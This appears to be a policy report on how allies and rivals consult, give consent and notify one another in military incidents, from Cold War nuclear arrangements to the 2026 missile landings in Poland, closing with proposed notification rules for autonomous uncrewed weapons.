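On the night of 19–20 November 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with missiles and drones, killing eight people. Meduza's *Poland issues air raid alerts as Russia attacks Ukraine* (2026) reports that at about 6:50 a.m. residents of the two Polish provinces bordering Ukraine received warnings of a possible air attack. Rzeszów airport, a transit point for Western military aid to Ukraine, suspended flights. Staff evacuated the control tower, and nine people had to take shelter.

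An object crashed and caught fire in a field at Nowy Lipowiec, about 60 kilometres from the border. A spokesman for the Polish military command said it was investigating two possible airspace violations. Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz then said that three objects had fallen: a Kh-101 missile at Nowy Lipowiec, a second missile at Rudnik nad Sanem and a jet-powered drone at Mołodycz. No one was hurt.

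The number of objects settled at three, but officials continued to disagree about what they were. Popa (2026), in *Consiliul NATO caută măsuri concrete după incursiunea unei rachete*, reported on the day of the Council meeting that Teresa Kubas-Hul, governor of the Subcarpathian province, had counted one cruise missile and two jet-powered drones. On 1 December, ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) referred to three missiles. That description may reflect later examination of the wreckage, or it may be shorthand.

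Allies could see that Russian weapons had landed in Poland without resolving this. The answer does bear on intent, though, because a navigation fault is a more plausible explanation for one stray drone than for three cruise missiles arriving on the same morning.

Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the strikes "an intentional provocation" on the first day, The Irish Times' *Nato jets scrambled after Russian missiles and drone hit Poland* (2026) reports. His main public argument was the location. Inquisitr's *Donald Tusk says Russian missile crash in Poland appears intentional* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "no coincidence" that the objects landed near Nowa Dęba, where a coalition of countries that support Ukraine was holding manoeuvres. The location is suggestive but proves little by itself, because Russia was firing many weapons towards the region that night. The Kremlin denied the accusation.

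Poland asked for additional NATO forces the same day, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Kh-101 missile and jet drone land in eastern Poland* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Rapporteur* (2026) that Poland had also planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for an emergency Council meeting. A NATO official described the meeting as part of the allies' ordinary consultations, according to Anadolu Agency's *NATO, Polonya hava sahasının ihlalini görüşmek için toplanacak*, published the day before it took place.

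The ambassadors met on Monday 23 November, and Paweł Zalewski, a deputy defence minister, was due to speak for Poland. Onalert's *ΝΑΤΟ* (2026) reports that NATO called the incident dangerous, held Russia fully responsible and deployed additional assets in response. Holding Russia responsible was a careful choice. Russia would be responsible whether the missiles strayed or were aimed, so the allies could agree without endorsing Tusk's claim about intent.

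Discussion continued despite the extra forces. On 1 December, eleven days after the incident, ABC News described NATO as still struggling to decide how to respond. The Council had taken three days to meet, so most of the delay came after the ambassadors had begun talking. A dispute over intercepting missiles above Ukraine followed later that month.

### Whether to use Article 4 sparingly

Warsaw may have had a reason to avoid the formal procedure. In late November 2026, Rapporteur, a news outlet that covers Brussels politics, reported that the office of NATO's Secretary General had advised members to hold back from invoking Article 4. According to Kommersant's account of the report, the office worried that frequent use would make the article meaningless. *В НАТО призвали страны реже запрашивать консультации по статье 4* (Ананьева, 2026), an item by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, attributes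 the story to two diplomats.

Two unnamed diplomats are weak evidence of a policy. Kommersant and Vesti don't independently confirm the account, since both repeat Rapporteur, and Vesti, as the state broadcaster, has an obvious interest in making NATO look hesitant. Still, the advice fits what allies did that month. It could plausibly have influenced Poland, although neither account shows that it did.

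The worry is reasonable. By making a formal request, a government signals to the public and the adversary that it considers the matter serious, and people then expect a result. If repeated requests produce only statements of concern, Moscow may conclude that nothing worse will follow. Events in September 2025 support this a little. NATO launched a new military operation, Eastern Sentry, two days after Poland's request, whereas its statement after the meeting Estonia requested mostly referred back to that operation. (Großwald credits the later meeting with launching Eastern Sentry, but NATO's statement dates the launch to 12 September.) However, the comparison is weak evidence because the two incidents were so different. Many drones had entered Poland and some had to be shot down, while the jets over Estonia left under escort.

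There is also little sign that members overuse the article. They have invoked it nine times since 1949, or about once every eight years, including three times since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Vesti's item of 25 November 2026 still lists the requests by Poland and Estonia in autumn 2025 as the latest, although in the 14 months after them drones repeatedly crossed into the Baltic states and Romania, and missiles fell in Poland. If the article is losing its force, overuse can hardly be the main cause.

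The newsletter Großwald has the opposite concern, that members are letting the procedure lapse. It compares the outcome of the August 2026 meeting with the statement on Estonia a year earlier. In 2025 NATO called Russia's behaviour escalatory and demanded that it stop. In 2026 NATO accused Russia of "increasing tolerance for risk", arguably a harsher judgement, but did so in a news item that made no demand and announced no new aircraft, sensors or rules for opening fire. Meanwhile, commanders had received more authority to shoot down intruders on their own. Großwald argues that this combination keeps the response below the level at which governments would have to make joint decisions.

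That argument is persuasive about August but less so about November, when Poland got a meeting within three days, and reinforcements, without citing Article 4. A low-key meeting can evidently achieve the same practical results, and it can also address a pattern of incidents before any one of them becomes a crisis. On 10 June 2026 the Council discussed security in the Black Sea, where uncrewed aircraft and boats had caused a growing number of incidents. Anadolu Agency's report of the talks does not mention Article 4.

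Quiet consultation also helps when the facts are uncertain. In November 2022 a missile killed two farmers in the Polish village of Przewodów, and Warsaw considered invoking Article 4. The incident does not appear on NATO's list of invocations. Investigators later concluded that a Ukrainian air defence system had fired the missile, according to Meduza. If Poland had made a formal request in the first hours, naming a Russian attack as the threat, withdrawing it would have been embarrassing. Similarly, after an autonomous incident, Ally B could ask for a routine meeting to find out why A's boat had fired, without first declaring that its security was under threat. B would then have no declaration to withdraw if its own radar turned out to be to blame.

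But a routine meeting happens only if other members are willing to hold it. Article 4 gives each member a right to be heard, which small states are most likely to need. If Ally A were the most powerful member of the alliance, it might prefer not to discuss its software in front of 31 other governments, and Ally C would have few means besides Article 4 to insist on a discussion. Official advice to use the article sparingly weakens C's position, because C would have to defend its decision to invoke the article as well as the concern that prompted it.

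More formal procedures may not solve this. The European Union has considered its own counterpart to Article 4, but defence ministers did not get answers to their questions about the proposal in September 2026, according to AiF's *Rapporteur* (2026), which cites the same Brussels outlet. NATO could more simply make the low-key meeting automatic. Members could list the events that require one, such as a death caused by an ally's uncrewed weapon or a threat of retaliation against a combined force, and set a deadline, in hours, for ambassadors to meet. No government would have to take the political risk of asking for a meeting. Any member that thought the routine meeting had failed could still request consultations under Article 4, and such requests would probably be rare enough to satisfy the Secretary General's office.

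## Consent: nuclear weapons and the use of bases

Some allies have obtained more than a right to be consulted, mainly over nuclear weapons and over bases on their own territory. The nuclear promises required consent in 1943 but soon required only consultation. Base agreements have lasted better, and Italy and Spain both refused to meet American requirements in 2026 during the war against Iran.

### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

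On 19 August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on an atomic bomb. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb "against third parties without each other's consent" (the full text is in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). In 1945 American officials told the British that they had decided to bomb Japan, and the British did not object, so the consent requirement was never tested by a disagreement. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, calls it debatable whether an objection would have changed anything.

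The veto was short-lived. According to the National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005), a collection of declassified documents, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ruled out sharing responsibility for such decisions. By then the United States also had a working bomb and needed British help much less.

Prime Minister Clement Attlee tried to recover some influence in December 1950, days after President Harry Truman alarmed London by saying that his government had always considered using the bomb in Korea. Truman told Attlee privately that he would not use it without consulting Britain unless the United States was under attack, but he refused to put this in writing. The public statement promised only to keep Britain "informed", which meant notification without a commitment to consult.

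Britain had more success when it asked about its own air bases, which American nuclear bombers were using. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", in the light of "the circumstances prevailing at the time". The second phrase gave Washington grounds to act without British agreement if it felt it had to act at once. When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he reaffirmed the promise on bases but declined to renew Truman's personal assurance. Beyond the bases, he offered to take "every possible step" to consult in an emergency.

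In 1960 Britain agreed to host American submarines armed with Polaris nuclear missiles. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suggested that the two governments decide jointly on any launch within 100 miles of Britain. President Eisenhower accepted a British right of consent only for launches inside British territorial waters.

Later presidents and prime ministers renewed these understandings whenever either country had a new leader. They kept them secret, partly because American officials feared that other NATO members would ask for the same.

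### The Athens Guidelines

Other members wanted a say, since a nuclear war in Europe would probably devastate their territory. At Athens in May 1962, NATO ministers approved guidelines in which the United States and Britain said they would consult the North Atlantic Council, "if time permits", before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. Officials later paraphrased the condition as "time and circumstances permitting".

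The strength of the promise to consult varied with the kind of Soviet attack. If Moscow used nuclear weapons first, ministers accepted that the chance to consult would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large conventional attack, they expected to consult. They firmly committed only for a more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, in which case a decision to use nuclear weapons "would be subject to prior consultation".

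Allies could therefore count on being consulted when events moved slowly, but might not be in a sudden nuclear attack, when the decision would matter most to them. The guidelines also set no procedure for deciding whether there was time, so in practice the nuclear power would judge that for itself. *No Annihilation Without Representation* quotes a 1985 report to a US Senate committee, which concluded that the condition made consultation optional and that commanders could receive nuclear weapons for use without consultation. An American memorandum of 1969 stated that even if SACEUR formally asked to use nuclear weapons, Washington would not have to consult NATO until it had tentatively decided to agree.

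American officials wanted to keep the rule loose because if a decision had to pass through one council or one communications channel, an enemy could delay it by destroying that channel. This is a good argument against giving the Council a veto, but a weaker one for saying nothing to allies while a request is under discussion, because a government can send a message without waiting for a reply.

The strait incident most resembles an ambiguous attack, the case in which the Athens commitment to consult was firmest. A similar rule for conventional weapons would be most useful in the first hours after the sinking, while the three governments were still arguing about the boat's records. Once the coastal state had launched missiles, Ally A could plausibly say that there was no longer time to consult.

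### Agreeing in advance

A leader with no time to consult allies may still act on a plan they helped write. John Foster Dulles made this point to NATO in April 1954, urging members to agree beforehand, as far as possible, on what they would do in various circumstances.

British and American negotiators produced such a plan in 1958. If the president and the prime minister had long warning of an attack, they would confer by telephone and follow a set sequence of decisions. If radar gave only short warning, commanders could send the bombers into the air at once, but the crews could not fly beyond a specified line without a further order. This would protect the bombers from an attack on their airfields and give the two leaders a little longer to decide whether to use them.

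Canada and the United States went further in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson and Prime Minister Lester Pearson approved a consultation agreement and an order to the commander of their joint air defence. In an emergency, that officer could use nuclear weapons without asking either government again, under delegated authority whose terms Canada had seen and accepted.

NATO also rehearsed these consultations. In a 1975 exercise called WINTEX, its top commanders sent warnings and then requests for nuclear weapons to a committee of member states. The committee discussed them, and the Secretary General passed its views to the nuclear powers. In London, a mock cabinet went through the messages and instructed the British ambassador.

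Messages in the exercises travelled so slowly that commanders had to send a warning well ahead of each request. Some governments took part only at a low level, and an American review of the 1977 exercise criticised players for tending to skip the hardest political decisions. A participant in a 1968 exercise noticed staff officers learning to make the military situation sound desperate enough to win approval.

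Officials probably did learn from rehearsal whom to call and what a commander would have to justify, which is very useful when there are only minutes to spare. But NATO never had to make the decision, and many of the leaders who would have made it had not practised. The plans with Britain and Canada seem more dependable because they specified what particular commanders could do before political leaders had finished consulting.

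### Nuclear consultation up to 2026

Newer arrangements give allies more meetings and exercises, but none gives them a veto.

| Arrangement | What allies receive | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Nuclear Planning Group, first met in 1967 | A voice in peacetime nuclear policy and planning | The American president or British prime minister, each for their own weapons |
| US–South Korea Nuclear Consultative Group, 2023 | Regular talks, and a promise of "every effort" to consult before nuclear use on the Korean Peninsula | The American president |
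| US–Japan guidelines for extended deterrence, December 2024 | Stronger procedures for consultation and communication, in an unpublished text | The American president |
| UK–French Northwood Declaration, July 2025 | Coordination between two independent nuclear forces | Each country's leader, for its own weapons |

Extended deterrence is the American commitment to defend an ally with all US forces, including nuclear ones. South Korea's group is meant to make that commitment more believable, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026). It met in Seoul in June 2026, and officials scheduled its seventh meeting for 7–8 December in Washington. With such frequent contact, American officials should at least know Seoul's views before a crisis starts. But the promise of "every effort" is close to Eisenhower's 1953 wording and has the same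 gap. President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that American authority to use nuclear weapons comes only from the president, whoever else joins the discussion.

The Japanese guidelines are harder to assess because the two governments have kept the text secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether the United States would notify Japan before launching a nuclear strike or how much notice it would give.

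Britain and France changed their practice the most during 2026. China Military Online's *First-ever UK-France joint nuclear exercise reflects Europe's security anxiety* (2026) reports that France let British officials watch one of its nuclear air exercises in December 2025, during the first meeting of the two countries' joint steering group. France had never admitted foreigners to one before. By October 2026, British Typhoon fighters were flying with French Rafales in another such exercise, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026). After a meeting in London in November, the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026) announced more technical cooperation and shared use of test facilities. The statement describes the two deterrents as independent and includes no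 duty to consult before using them.

France has opened similar talks with countries that have no nuclear weapons. It set up a panel with Germany in March 2026, with tacit American support, according to Höller's *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (2026). The Hague Insider's *First meeting of new Nuclear Steering Group between France and the Netherlands* (2026) reports that France and the Netherlands first met in October. France's record suggests caution about what Germany and the Netherlands will gain. West Germany spent over a decade asking for a say over short-range French missiles that would probably have landed on German soil. President François Mitterrand promised consultation in 1986, but when the Cold War ended, the two governments had still not settled how it would work.

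### What base agreements require

A host state is in a stronger position because foreign aircraft need its runways. Its rights depend on what the visiting force wants to do.

Japan and the United States agreed, in notes exchanged alongside their 1960 security treaty, that the United States must consult Japan before making major changes to its forces or their equipment there, or using bases there for combat operations other than the defence of Japan. Eisenhower assured the Japanese prime minister at the time that the United States did not intend to act against Japan's wishes in such matters, which brought consultation close to consent.

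The two governments also secretly agreed in 1960 that American forces could strike from Japan without prior consultation if fighting resumed in Korea. A panel appointed by Japan's foreign minister confirmed the agreement in 2010. As at Athens, the exception covered the case where the ally was most likely to need consultation, since Korea was the nearest and most likely war.

Italy's 1954 agreements separate what American forces may do on their own from what needs the Italian government's permission, according to Il Post's *Quali sono questi accordi sulle basi americane* (2026). Spain's 1988 defence agreement lets the United States use Spanish bases and airspace for agreed purposes and requires the Spanish government's prior authorisation for anything else. Britain relies on the 1952 promise of a joint decision.

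These rules would apply in part to autonomous weapons, though none was written with them in mind. If Ally C had an agreement like Spain's, A's boats could patrol from C's port for the common defence, but A would need new permission from C to send them against the coastal state.

### Italy, Spain and Britain in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Matthijs (2026) writes in *Europe's Disjointed Response to the U.S.–Israeli War With Iran* that Washington had held "little to no consultation" with European allies while expecting to use their bases. This does not establish how much advance notice each ally had.

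In late March Italy refused to let American military aircraft land at Sigonella, an air base in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East. The newspaper Corriere della Sera, which broke the story, said the aircraft included bombers. According to L'Orient Today's *Europe pushes back on US military operations* (2026), the newspaper reported that Italy refused because the Americans had not requested clearance and nobody had consulted Italy's military leadership. *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover* (Kington, 2026) adds that using the base for this war fell outside the agreements and would have needed parliament's approval.

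Defence Minister Guido Crosetto denied any rift with Washington or change of policy. According to Arab News' *Europe pushes back on some US military operations* (2026), he said that the American bases were still active and that only uses outside the agreements needed special permission. The refusal is compatible with his claim that policy had not changed, since Italy was applying an existing rule. His denial of a rift is less convincing, because by June Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni was publicly asking President Donald Trump to respect the base agreements.

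That month the NATO Secretary General, Mark Rutte, said that 500 American aircraft had taken off from bases in Italy. The Italian defence ministry called the message misleading and insisted that Italy had always respected its treaties (LaPresse, *Rutte rivela*, 2026). Italy said it had authorised only technical activities (Lo Pipero, *Rutte e i voli USA dall'Italia*, 2026). Both statements could be true, because a host can refuse to allow bombing raids from its bases and still support them by allowing cargo flights.

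Spain refused more broadly. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez barred American forces from using Spanish bases against Iran, and held to this after Trump threatened to cut off relations. On 30 March the government announced it had closed its airspace to American aircraft involved in the attacks. Defence Minister Margarita Robles said the ban had been in force since the first day and that Spain would open its bases only for the collective defence of NATO allies.

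Britain set conditions on American use of Diego Garcia, a base in the Indian Ocean. It restricted use at first, and later allowed operations to defend allies in the region and protect Israel. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would not join the war itself without "a lawful basis and a viable, thought-through plan", according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe favors tepid response to Trump's Iran operation* (2026). The line between defending allies and attacking Iran resembles the one between interception and an escalatory response, but it may be hard to enforce because destroying a missile launcher in Iran could count as either.

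Germany could have withheld at least as much, since it hosts Ramstein, the largest American base in Europe. Early in the war, it said it was placing no restrictions on the base, although its president later said he believed the war was illegal.

### Whether allies must control something to be asked

These cases suggest that a state reliably asks its allies only when they control something it needs. Eisenhower kept the promise about British bases and dropped the wider one. In the early 1960s Italy, which was to host American missiles that neither country could fire alone, demanded the same joint control over every American nuclear weapon on its soil. American officials first offered vague wording, then accepted the demand. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, the United States could act without its NATO allies and did not consult them.

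Allies have also obtained promises to consult them without controlling anything so specific. The Athens Guidelines covered nuclear use anywhere in the world and extended to members that hosted no weapons. In 1968 NATO agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected, including those on whose territory the weapons would explode. West Germany could not have stopped France from firing its missiles, yet Mitterrand eventually pledged to consult it. These promises do not show that a nuclear power actually consulted its allies before a decision it could take alone.

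In the more damaging counterexamples, allies had control and still weren't asked. In the summer of 1950, the American air force began sending nuclear weapons to Goose Bay, a base it was leasing from Canada, months before the two governments had any arrangement for consultation. The National Security Archive's *US nuclear weapons posture during cold war* (2020) describes a Kennedy-era document covering countries that hosted American nuclear weapons but whose governments Washington thought it did not need to consult. In 2026, the United States needed the runway at Sigonella and was required by treaty to ask Italy, but reportedly did not ask.

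An ally with control therefore seems to have a good chance of refusing if it finds out in time, but control doesn't ensure that anyone will ask for its consent. The need for an ally's help also varies. Victoria Coates, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Washington Examiner that she saw no need for European participation in the Iran war. If commanders agree with her, a host's refusal may mean only that they have to fly farther.

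Not all allies want to be asked for consent. In the mid-1950s some in the Danish government worried that if Denmark were known to have a right to influence nuclear decisions, it would bear responsibility for them and face strong pressure from voters to say no. Ally C might feel the same about the boats in its port. If it had approved each sortie, it could hardly tell the coastal state afterwards that it had no part in the sinking.

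Armed uncrewed boats weaken a host's control in another way. Italy could refuse the aircraft at Sigonella because they had to land there. Ally C can stop a boat from leaving harbour, but Ally A may be able to change its target settings by radio once it is at sea. The boat could then carry out a mission C had not approved, unless the two governments had agreed, perhaps in an annex on autonomous weapons, that new settings need new consent.

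## Notification: what crisis agreements require

Rivals have written more precise rules for warning one another than most allies have. Starting in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on when to report nuclear accidents, naval incidents and missile tests, and India and Pakistan later adopted similar rules. Few of these agreements would apply to an incident involving an autonomous weapon, but they show what a duty to notify must specify and how it can fail.

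A workable notification rule has five parts: the event that triggers the duty to report, the deadline for sending the message, the channel (the office or line that carries it), the required content, and the meaning of silence. Both sides need to know what silence means because a government that hears nothing may wrongly conclude that nothing has happened, or that the other side is hiding an attack.

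### The agreements compared

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces the American and Soviet rules to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the standoff over Berlin. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963. In arms talks a few years later, the United States proposed that each side report accidental or unexplained nuclear incidents, and the two governments adopted the idea in the 1971 accidents agreement.

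The Vienna Document is broader. Its confidence-building measures cover the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and every NATO member.

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Channel | Content | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | An unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on warning systems, or a planned missile launch towards the other side | Immediately for incidents, in advance for launches | Hotline for urgent messages | Not specified | Not stated |
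| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft, and incidents between the two forces | Usually three to five days ahead for planned actions, no set hours for incidents | Public notices for planned actions, naval attachés for incidents | The area to avoid, but not the type of danger | Not stated |
| US–Soviet Prevention of Nuclear War agreement, 1973 | A risk of nuclear conflict | Immediately | Not specified | Urgent consultations, with no set message | Not stated |
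| US–Soviet missile launch agreement, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours ahead | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in each capital | Date, launch area and impact area | After a notice, the launch may be up to four days late or cancelled |
| Vienna Document, unusual activities | Significant, unscheduled military activity that worries another state | Reply within 48 hours of a request | OSCE communications network | An explanation | The worried state can seek a meeting |
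| Vienna Document, hazardous incidents | A hazardous military incident in Europe | Promptly, with no set hours | Named contact points | Whatever information is available | An affected state can ask for clarification |
| India–Pakistan missile test agreement, 2005 | A planned test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile | At least three days before a five-day launch window | Foreign ministries and high commissions | A standard form | Not stated |
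| India–Pakistan nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | A nuclear weapons accident that risks fallout or war | Immediately | Hotlines between senior diplomats and between military operations chiefs | Not specified | Not stated |

Crisis agreements set precise deadlines only for events whose timing a government controls. A government planning a missile test can give 24 hours' notice. Accidents are unplanned, so the accident agreements require notice "immediately" but leave open when that duty begins. It could begin when a crew sees that something is wrong, or only when ministers are sure of it, which may be a day later.

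The notification rule in the 1971 agreement is the most useful precedent for autonomous weapons. It covers any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident", so a government cannot delay its report by saying it does not yet know the cause. The rule applies only to nuclear weapons, but its wording would otherwise cover the sinking in the strait.

Silence is easiest to interpret under the 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (text from the U.S. Department of State), because every launch requires a notice and an unannounced one stands out. Accident reporting cannot work that way, since silence may mean that nothing happened, that the operator has not noticed, or that the operator is hiding something. The other side therefore needs a right to ask. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops on Ukraine's border. Russia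 did not answer within 48 hours and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine then requested. Its silence gave other governments one more reason to expect the invasion that began on 24 February, though it did not reveal Russia's plans.

### Which agreements states still observe

According to Alberque and colleagues, the United States and Russia still announce missile launches to each other under their 1988 agreement. The announcements have continued even though New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The researchers conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive schemes have often failed.

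The older American–Russian agreements also formally remain in force. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed those of 1971 and 1972 as in force in January 2020, and the 1973 agreement has no end date. There is also evidence that the Incidents at Sea agreement has been used, since delegations met in Moscow for its annual review in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy (2021). In a later message, the Navy complained that American units were reporting too few incidents with Russian forces, which weakened the American position at these reviews.

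That agreement probably helped reduce incidents during the Cold War. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Relations between the superpowers had also changed in other ways, which may explain part of the decline.

Russia has largely stopped implementing the Vienna Document since it invaded Ukraine, while India and Pakistan have kept both of their agreements.

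### What allies have instead

The Vienna Document is the only agreement in the table that also applies between allies. In theory, one NATO member could use it to ask another about a hazardous incident in Europe. Ukraine, whose drones strayed into the Baltic states in 2026, also participates. But the document is not legally binding, sets no deadline in hours for such incidents, and would not have covered the shootdowns in Kuwait.

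Outside treaty procedures, allies rely on liaison officers, combined headquarters and shared radar pictures. These links are often faster, but they can fail without warning. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, for example, was operating without its full link to headquarters. NATO has a standard for investigating aircraft accidents that involve more than one member, but it covers inquiries, which come after notification. No published agreement appears to entitle an ally to receive, within a set time, a report on an incident involving an autonomous weapon.

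Ships in a combined force may have different duties to notify outside states. American ships must follow the 1972 agreement even under NATO command, according to the U.S. Navy's instruction *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008). Their crews must promptly report a suspected violation by message, giving positions, courses, speeds and any signals exchanged, so that the navy can soon discuss it with the Russian naval attaché. A detailed report must follow within 15 working days. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists only twelve NATO members with such agreements. An allied frigate sailing beside the American ship might therefore have no similar channel to Moscow, and the instruction gives its government no right to see the American report.

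The 1973 agreement shows most clearly how a promise to a rival can be firmer than one to an ally. The *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1973) says that if a risk of nuclear war appears, Washington and Moscow "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other". It makes no exception for lack of time, whereas NATO's Athens Guidelines had promised America's allies consultation before nuclear use only if time permitted. The duties differed, since the allies were to discuss a decision to use nuclear weapons and the superpowers were to discuss how to avoid nuclear war.

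The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War leaves each superpower "free to inform" its allies about the progress and outcome of the talks, but does not oblige it to. A separate article preserves existing obligations to allies, but the agreement gives them no new enforceable rights. The US State Department's *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* states that the United States "of course" applies the freedom to inform to its allies. Four months after the signing, during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, and most NATO governments learned of it only afterwards.

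The later *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1989) makes slightly more provision for countries where an incident takes place. If an incident between American and Soviet forces occurs on an ally's territory, the superpower concerned has "the right to consult with its ally" about what to do, but the ally has no right to insist on consultation.

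### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had told neighbouring governments, including Russia's, weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw a rocket on a path like that of an American missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea.

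The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for conferring about a launch, for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after take-off. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the episode was. A single rocket made little sense as a surprise attack, and relations between Moscow and Washington were fairly good.

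Norway had sent the right information in good time, but the failure happened inside the Russian government. Under a rule that only requires a state to send notice, this would have counted as a success. The sender needs confirmation that the notice has reached the people who would otherwise raise the alarm, and joint warning centres are one way to put the sender in direct contact with them. In the strait, a message to Ally B's foreign ministry would do little good if the captain of B's frigate did not know that A's other boats were still armed and nearby.

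### The Indian missile, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked it for about seven minutes before it crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country. The missile carried no live warhead and killed nobody, though it damaged property.

Pakistan's military spokesman announced the intrusion the next day and demanded an explanation. India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable. In August India dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed procedures, so the first explanation was at best incomplete.

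Neither of the two countries' notification agreements clearly covered the event. The 2005 agreement applies to planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. The 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, and the BrahMos was a conventional weapon. While the missile was in the air, Pakistan's radar operators could not have known it was conventional.

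Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once, although a hotline connected the two countries' military operations chiefs. India might not have been able to call during the flight, but within the hour it could have told Pakistan that it had fired one missile by mistake, that the missile had no warhead, and that no others were coming. It could have said this before knowing why the missile had launched. Pakistan fortunately showed restraint without this information, but a notification rule should not depend on such restraint.

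### The gap for uncrewed craft

The India–Pakistan agreements did not clearly cover the 2022 launch, partly because of the type of missile. In other cases the difficulty is that nobody is on board. On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, over the Black Sea. American commanders said the Russians dumped fuel on it and one fighter then struck its propeller, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. American video released two days later shows a fighter dumping fuel and, after a break in the picture, a bent propeller. This fits the American account much better than the Russian one.

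The Incidents at Sea agreement did not protect the drone because it defines aircraft as "manned" craft. The 1989 agreement covers any military aircraft except spacecraft, and it protects equipment as well as people. But it restricts only four activities: straying into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, interference with command networks, and hampering forces in an area that both governments have designated for special caution. Dumping fuel on a drone over open sea would be restricted only if both governments had designated that area.

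Communication after the collision worked better than the rules did. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day without first having to settle whether a drone counted as an aircraft.

Agreements with China have similar gaps. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy captain, points out in War on the Rocks that a 2014 American–Chinese memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It includes a rule against shining lights at another ship's bridge, but none about blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Uncrewed craft may also lack the equipment to communicate on the usual frequencies.

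Even the rules that cover uncrewed craft tend to assume that somebody knows where the craft are. Under the 1989 agreement, personnel who realise that they may cross a border by accident must keep trying to contact the other side. A pilot can do that, but the operators of a drone that has lost its link may not realise that it is heading for a border.

### Proposed rules for autonomous systems

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021) proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement", the most developed proposal so far. It would adapt the Incidents at Sea agreement to autonomous craft, mainly in the air and at sea. States would agree on how such craft should behave near one another's forces, share information before deploying them in disputed areas, and set up military channels for questions, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress.

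Horowitz and Scharre want the rules to govern behaviour because outsiders can observe it but cannot inspect the software. Ideally, a state that broke the rules would also be worse off for it. For example, every country might declare that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first, which gives the others a reason to hold fire. The boats in the strait could not have followed such a rule, because Ally A had set them to attack craft that were merely approaching.

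The proposal also includes marking autonomous craft with lights, paint or radio signals. This part is less convincing because many systems switch between modes, and CNAS itself warns that a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal. Agreed rules also don't guarantee good behaviour. American and Chinese forces still have incidents despite several agreements, and submarine crews in the First World War abandoned the old rules for attacking merchant ships because surfacing to obey them was too dangerous.

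Shugart's proposals are narrower and build on existing texts. One would let a state signal that it has lost control of an uncrewed craft. If India had been able to send such a signal in 2022, Pakistan would have known within minutes that the missile was not an attack. The signal would not help when a weapon runs on bad settings, as the boat in the strait may have, because its operators would not know they had anything to report.

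He also proposes exclusion zones where states could operate uncrewed craft only if they were unarmed. He doubts that Washington and Beijing would accept permanent zones, but either could announce a temporary one when tensions rise. If they cannot agree on anything, the United States, alone or with its allies, could declare that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft.

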